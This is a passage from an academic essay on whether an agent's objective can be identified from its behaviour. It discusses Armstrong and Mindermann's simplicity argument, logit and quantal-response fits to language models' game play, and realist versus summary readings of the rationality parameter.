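4. Preferring simple explanations does not help. One can say that the agent has no objective and just follows its policy, or that it perfectly maximizes a reward for doing exactly what it does. Both are hardly longer to state than the policy itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it produces.
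5. Reversing both the objective and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. An agent that pursues a goal competently acts just like one that has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it, and the two descriptions are about equally long.
6. The explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify the agent's biases in detail, so it is probably longer than the trivial ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the third step outright, and the fourth and fifth for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture the sixth, citing evidence that human biases are complex and that people disagree about what is rational. Even without this conjecture, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an objective from its opposite.

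The logit rule also allows such explanations. Any set of positive choice frequencies is a logit response with λ = 1 to utilities equal to the logarithms of those frequencies. A λ of −1.27, which fitted the language models' cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, gives the same choice probabilities as a λ of 1.27 for a player who wants to lose points.

#### Replies

One reply is to assume a structure for the errors. If the agent follows the logit rule with a known positive λ, its choice frequencies reveal the differences in utility. This assumption excludes the trivial and reversed explanations without giving evidence against them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer needs such assumptions, and suggest that people share some, since they often agree about one another's irrationality. The two authors object to noisy rationality in particular because human errors are systematic.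 An observer who expects random errors will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

Varying the payoffs helps only with assumptions like these. A record of behaviour under every payoff table is still a policy, though a larger one, so the third step applies to it too. But if one assumes that utility depends on payoffs in a fixed way and that λ stays constant, behaviour under new payoffs can separate altruism from error, as in the previous section, and can also show that the assumptions are wrong.

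Evidence from inside the agent does not depend on the first premise. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on models' internal activations and recovered the fitted utilities more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about the preferences, but not that the model uses it to choose. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed an internal mechanism and observed different play, which is better evidence of a cause. Researchers still have to decide which internal quantity counts as the objective and which as a bias.

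### A decision process or a summary

On a realist reading, QRE describes an agent that responds to expected payoffs when it decides, with noise from either hidden shocks or mistakes. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, argue that noisy introspection fits only if the noise comes from mistakes, because there is no reason for shocks with a commonly known distribution to grow with each step of reasoning.

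On the other reading, λ only summarizes choice frequencies, and the "utility" is an index that the researcher supplies. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) adopt this reading in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, the corrected version of their study. For the bluffing game, their estimator still uses the first version's payoffs, which differ from the game's actual payoffs, and a fixed rule for updating beliefs about the opponent. The resulting λ measures how sharply choices respond to that index. Such a summary doesn't require the agent to have a utility, but it is justified only if it predicts behavior, and it did not predict the models' bluffing.

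The two readings differ most when payoffs change. Suppose an agent takes A 73 per cent of the time when A pays 1 more than B. The table shows what several explanations of that frequency imply for other payoffs, assuming that the deterministic players never switch away from an action when its advantage grows.

| Source of the 73% | A pays 2 more | A pays 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| One utility, λ = 1 | 88% | 27% |
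| Two deterministic players | 73–100% | 0–73% |
| λ = 2, with a bias of 2.1 in the log odds towards the first-listed action and balanced orders | 93% | 27% |
| Fixed frequencies that ignore payoffs | 73% | 73% |

A realist with grounds for the first row can predict 88 per cent without further data. They can also predict the effect of changes to things other than payoffs, such as stating each action's expected payoff in the prompt. Someone with only a summary can predict further play of the same game under the same mix of prompts. With data from several payoff differences, they can also interpolate between those, but any prediction outside that range is a guess until tested.

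The realist reading has independent support for a program trained by self-play with a known reward and entropy bonus, as long as later adjustments haven't changed its play much. For language models, the evidence mostly favours the summary reading. Their rankings of outcomes are too orderly to be arbitrary, but the dollar values they give those outcomes depend on the question format, and the λ values fitted to Foster's data changed with the payoffs. A realist could still be right about a particular model within one question format if the λ fitted to that model also predicted its choices at new payoffs.
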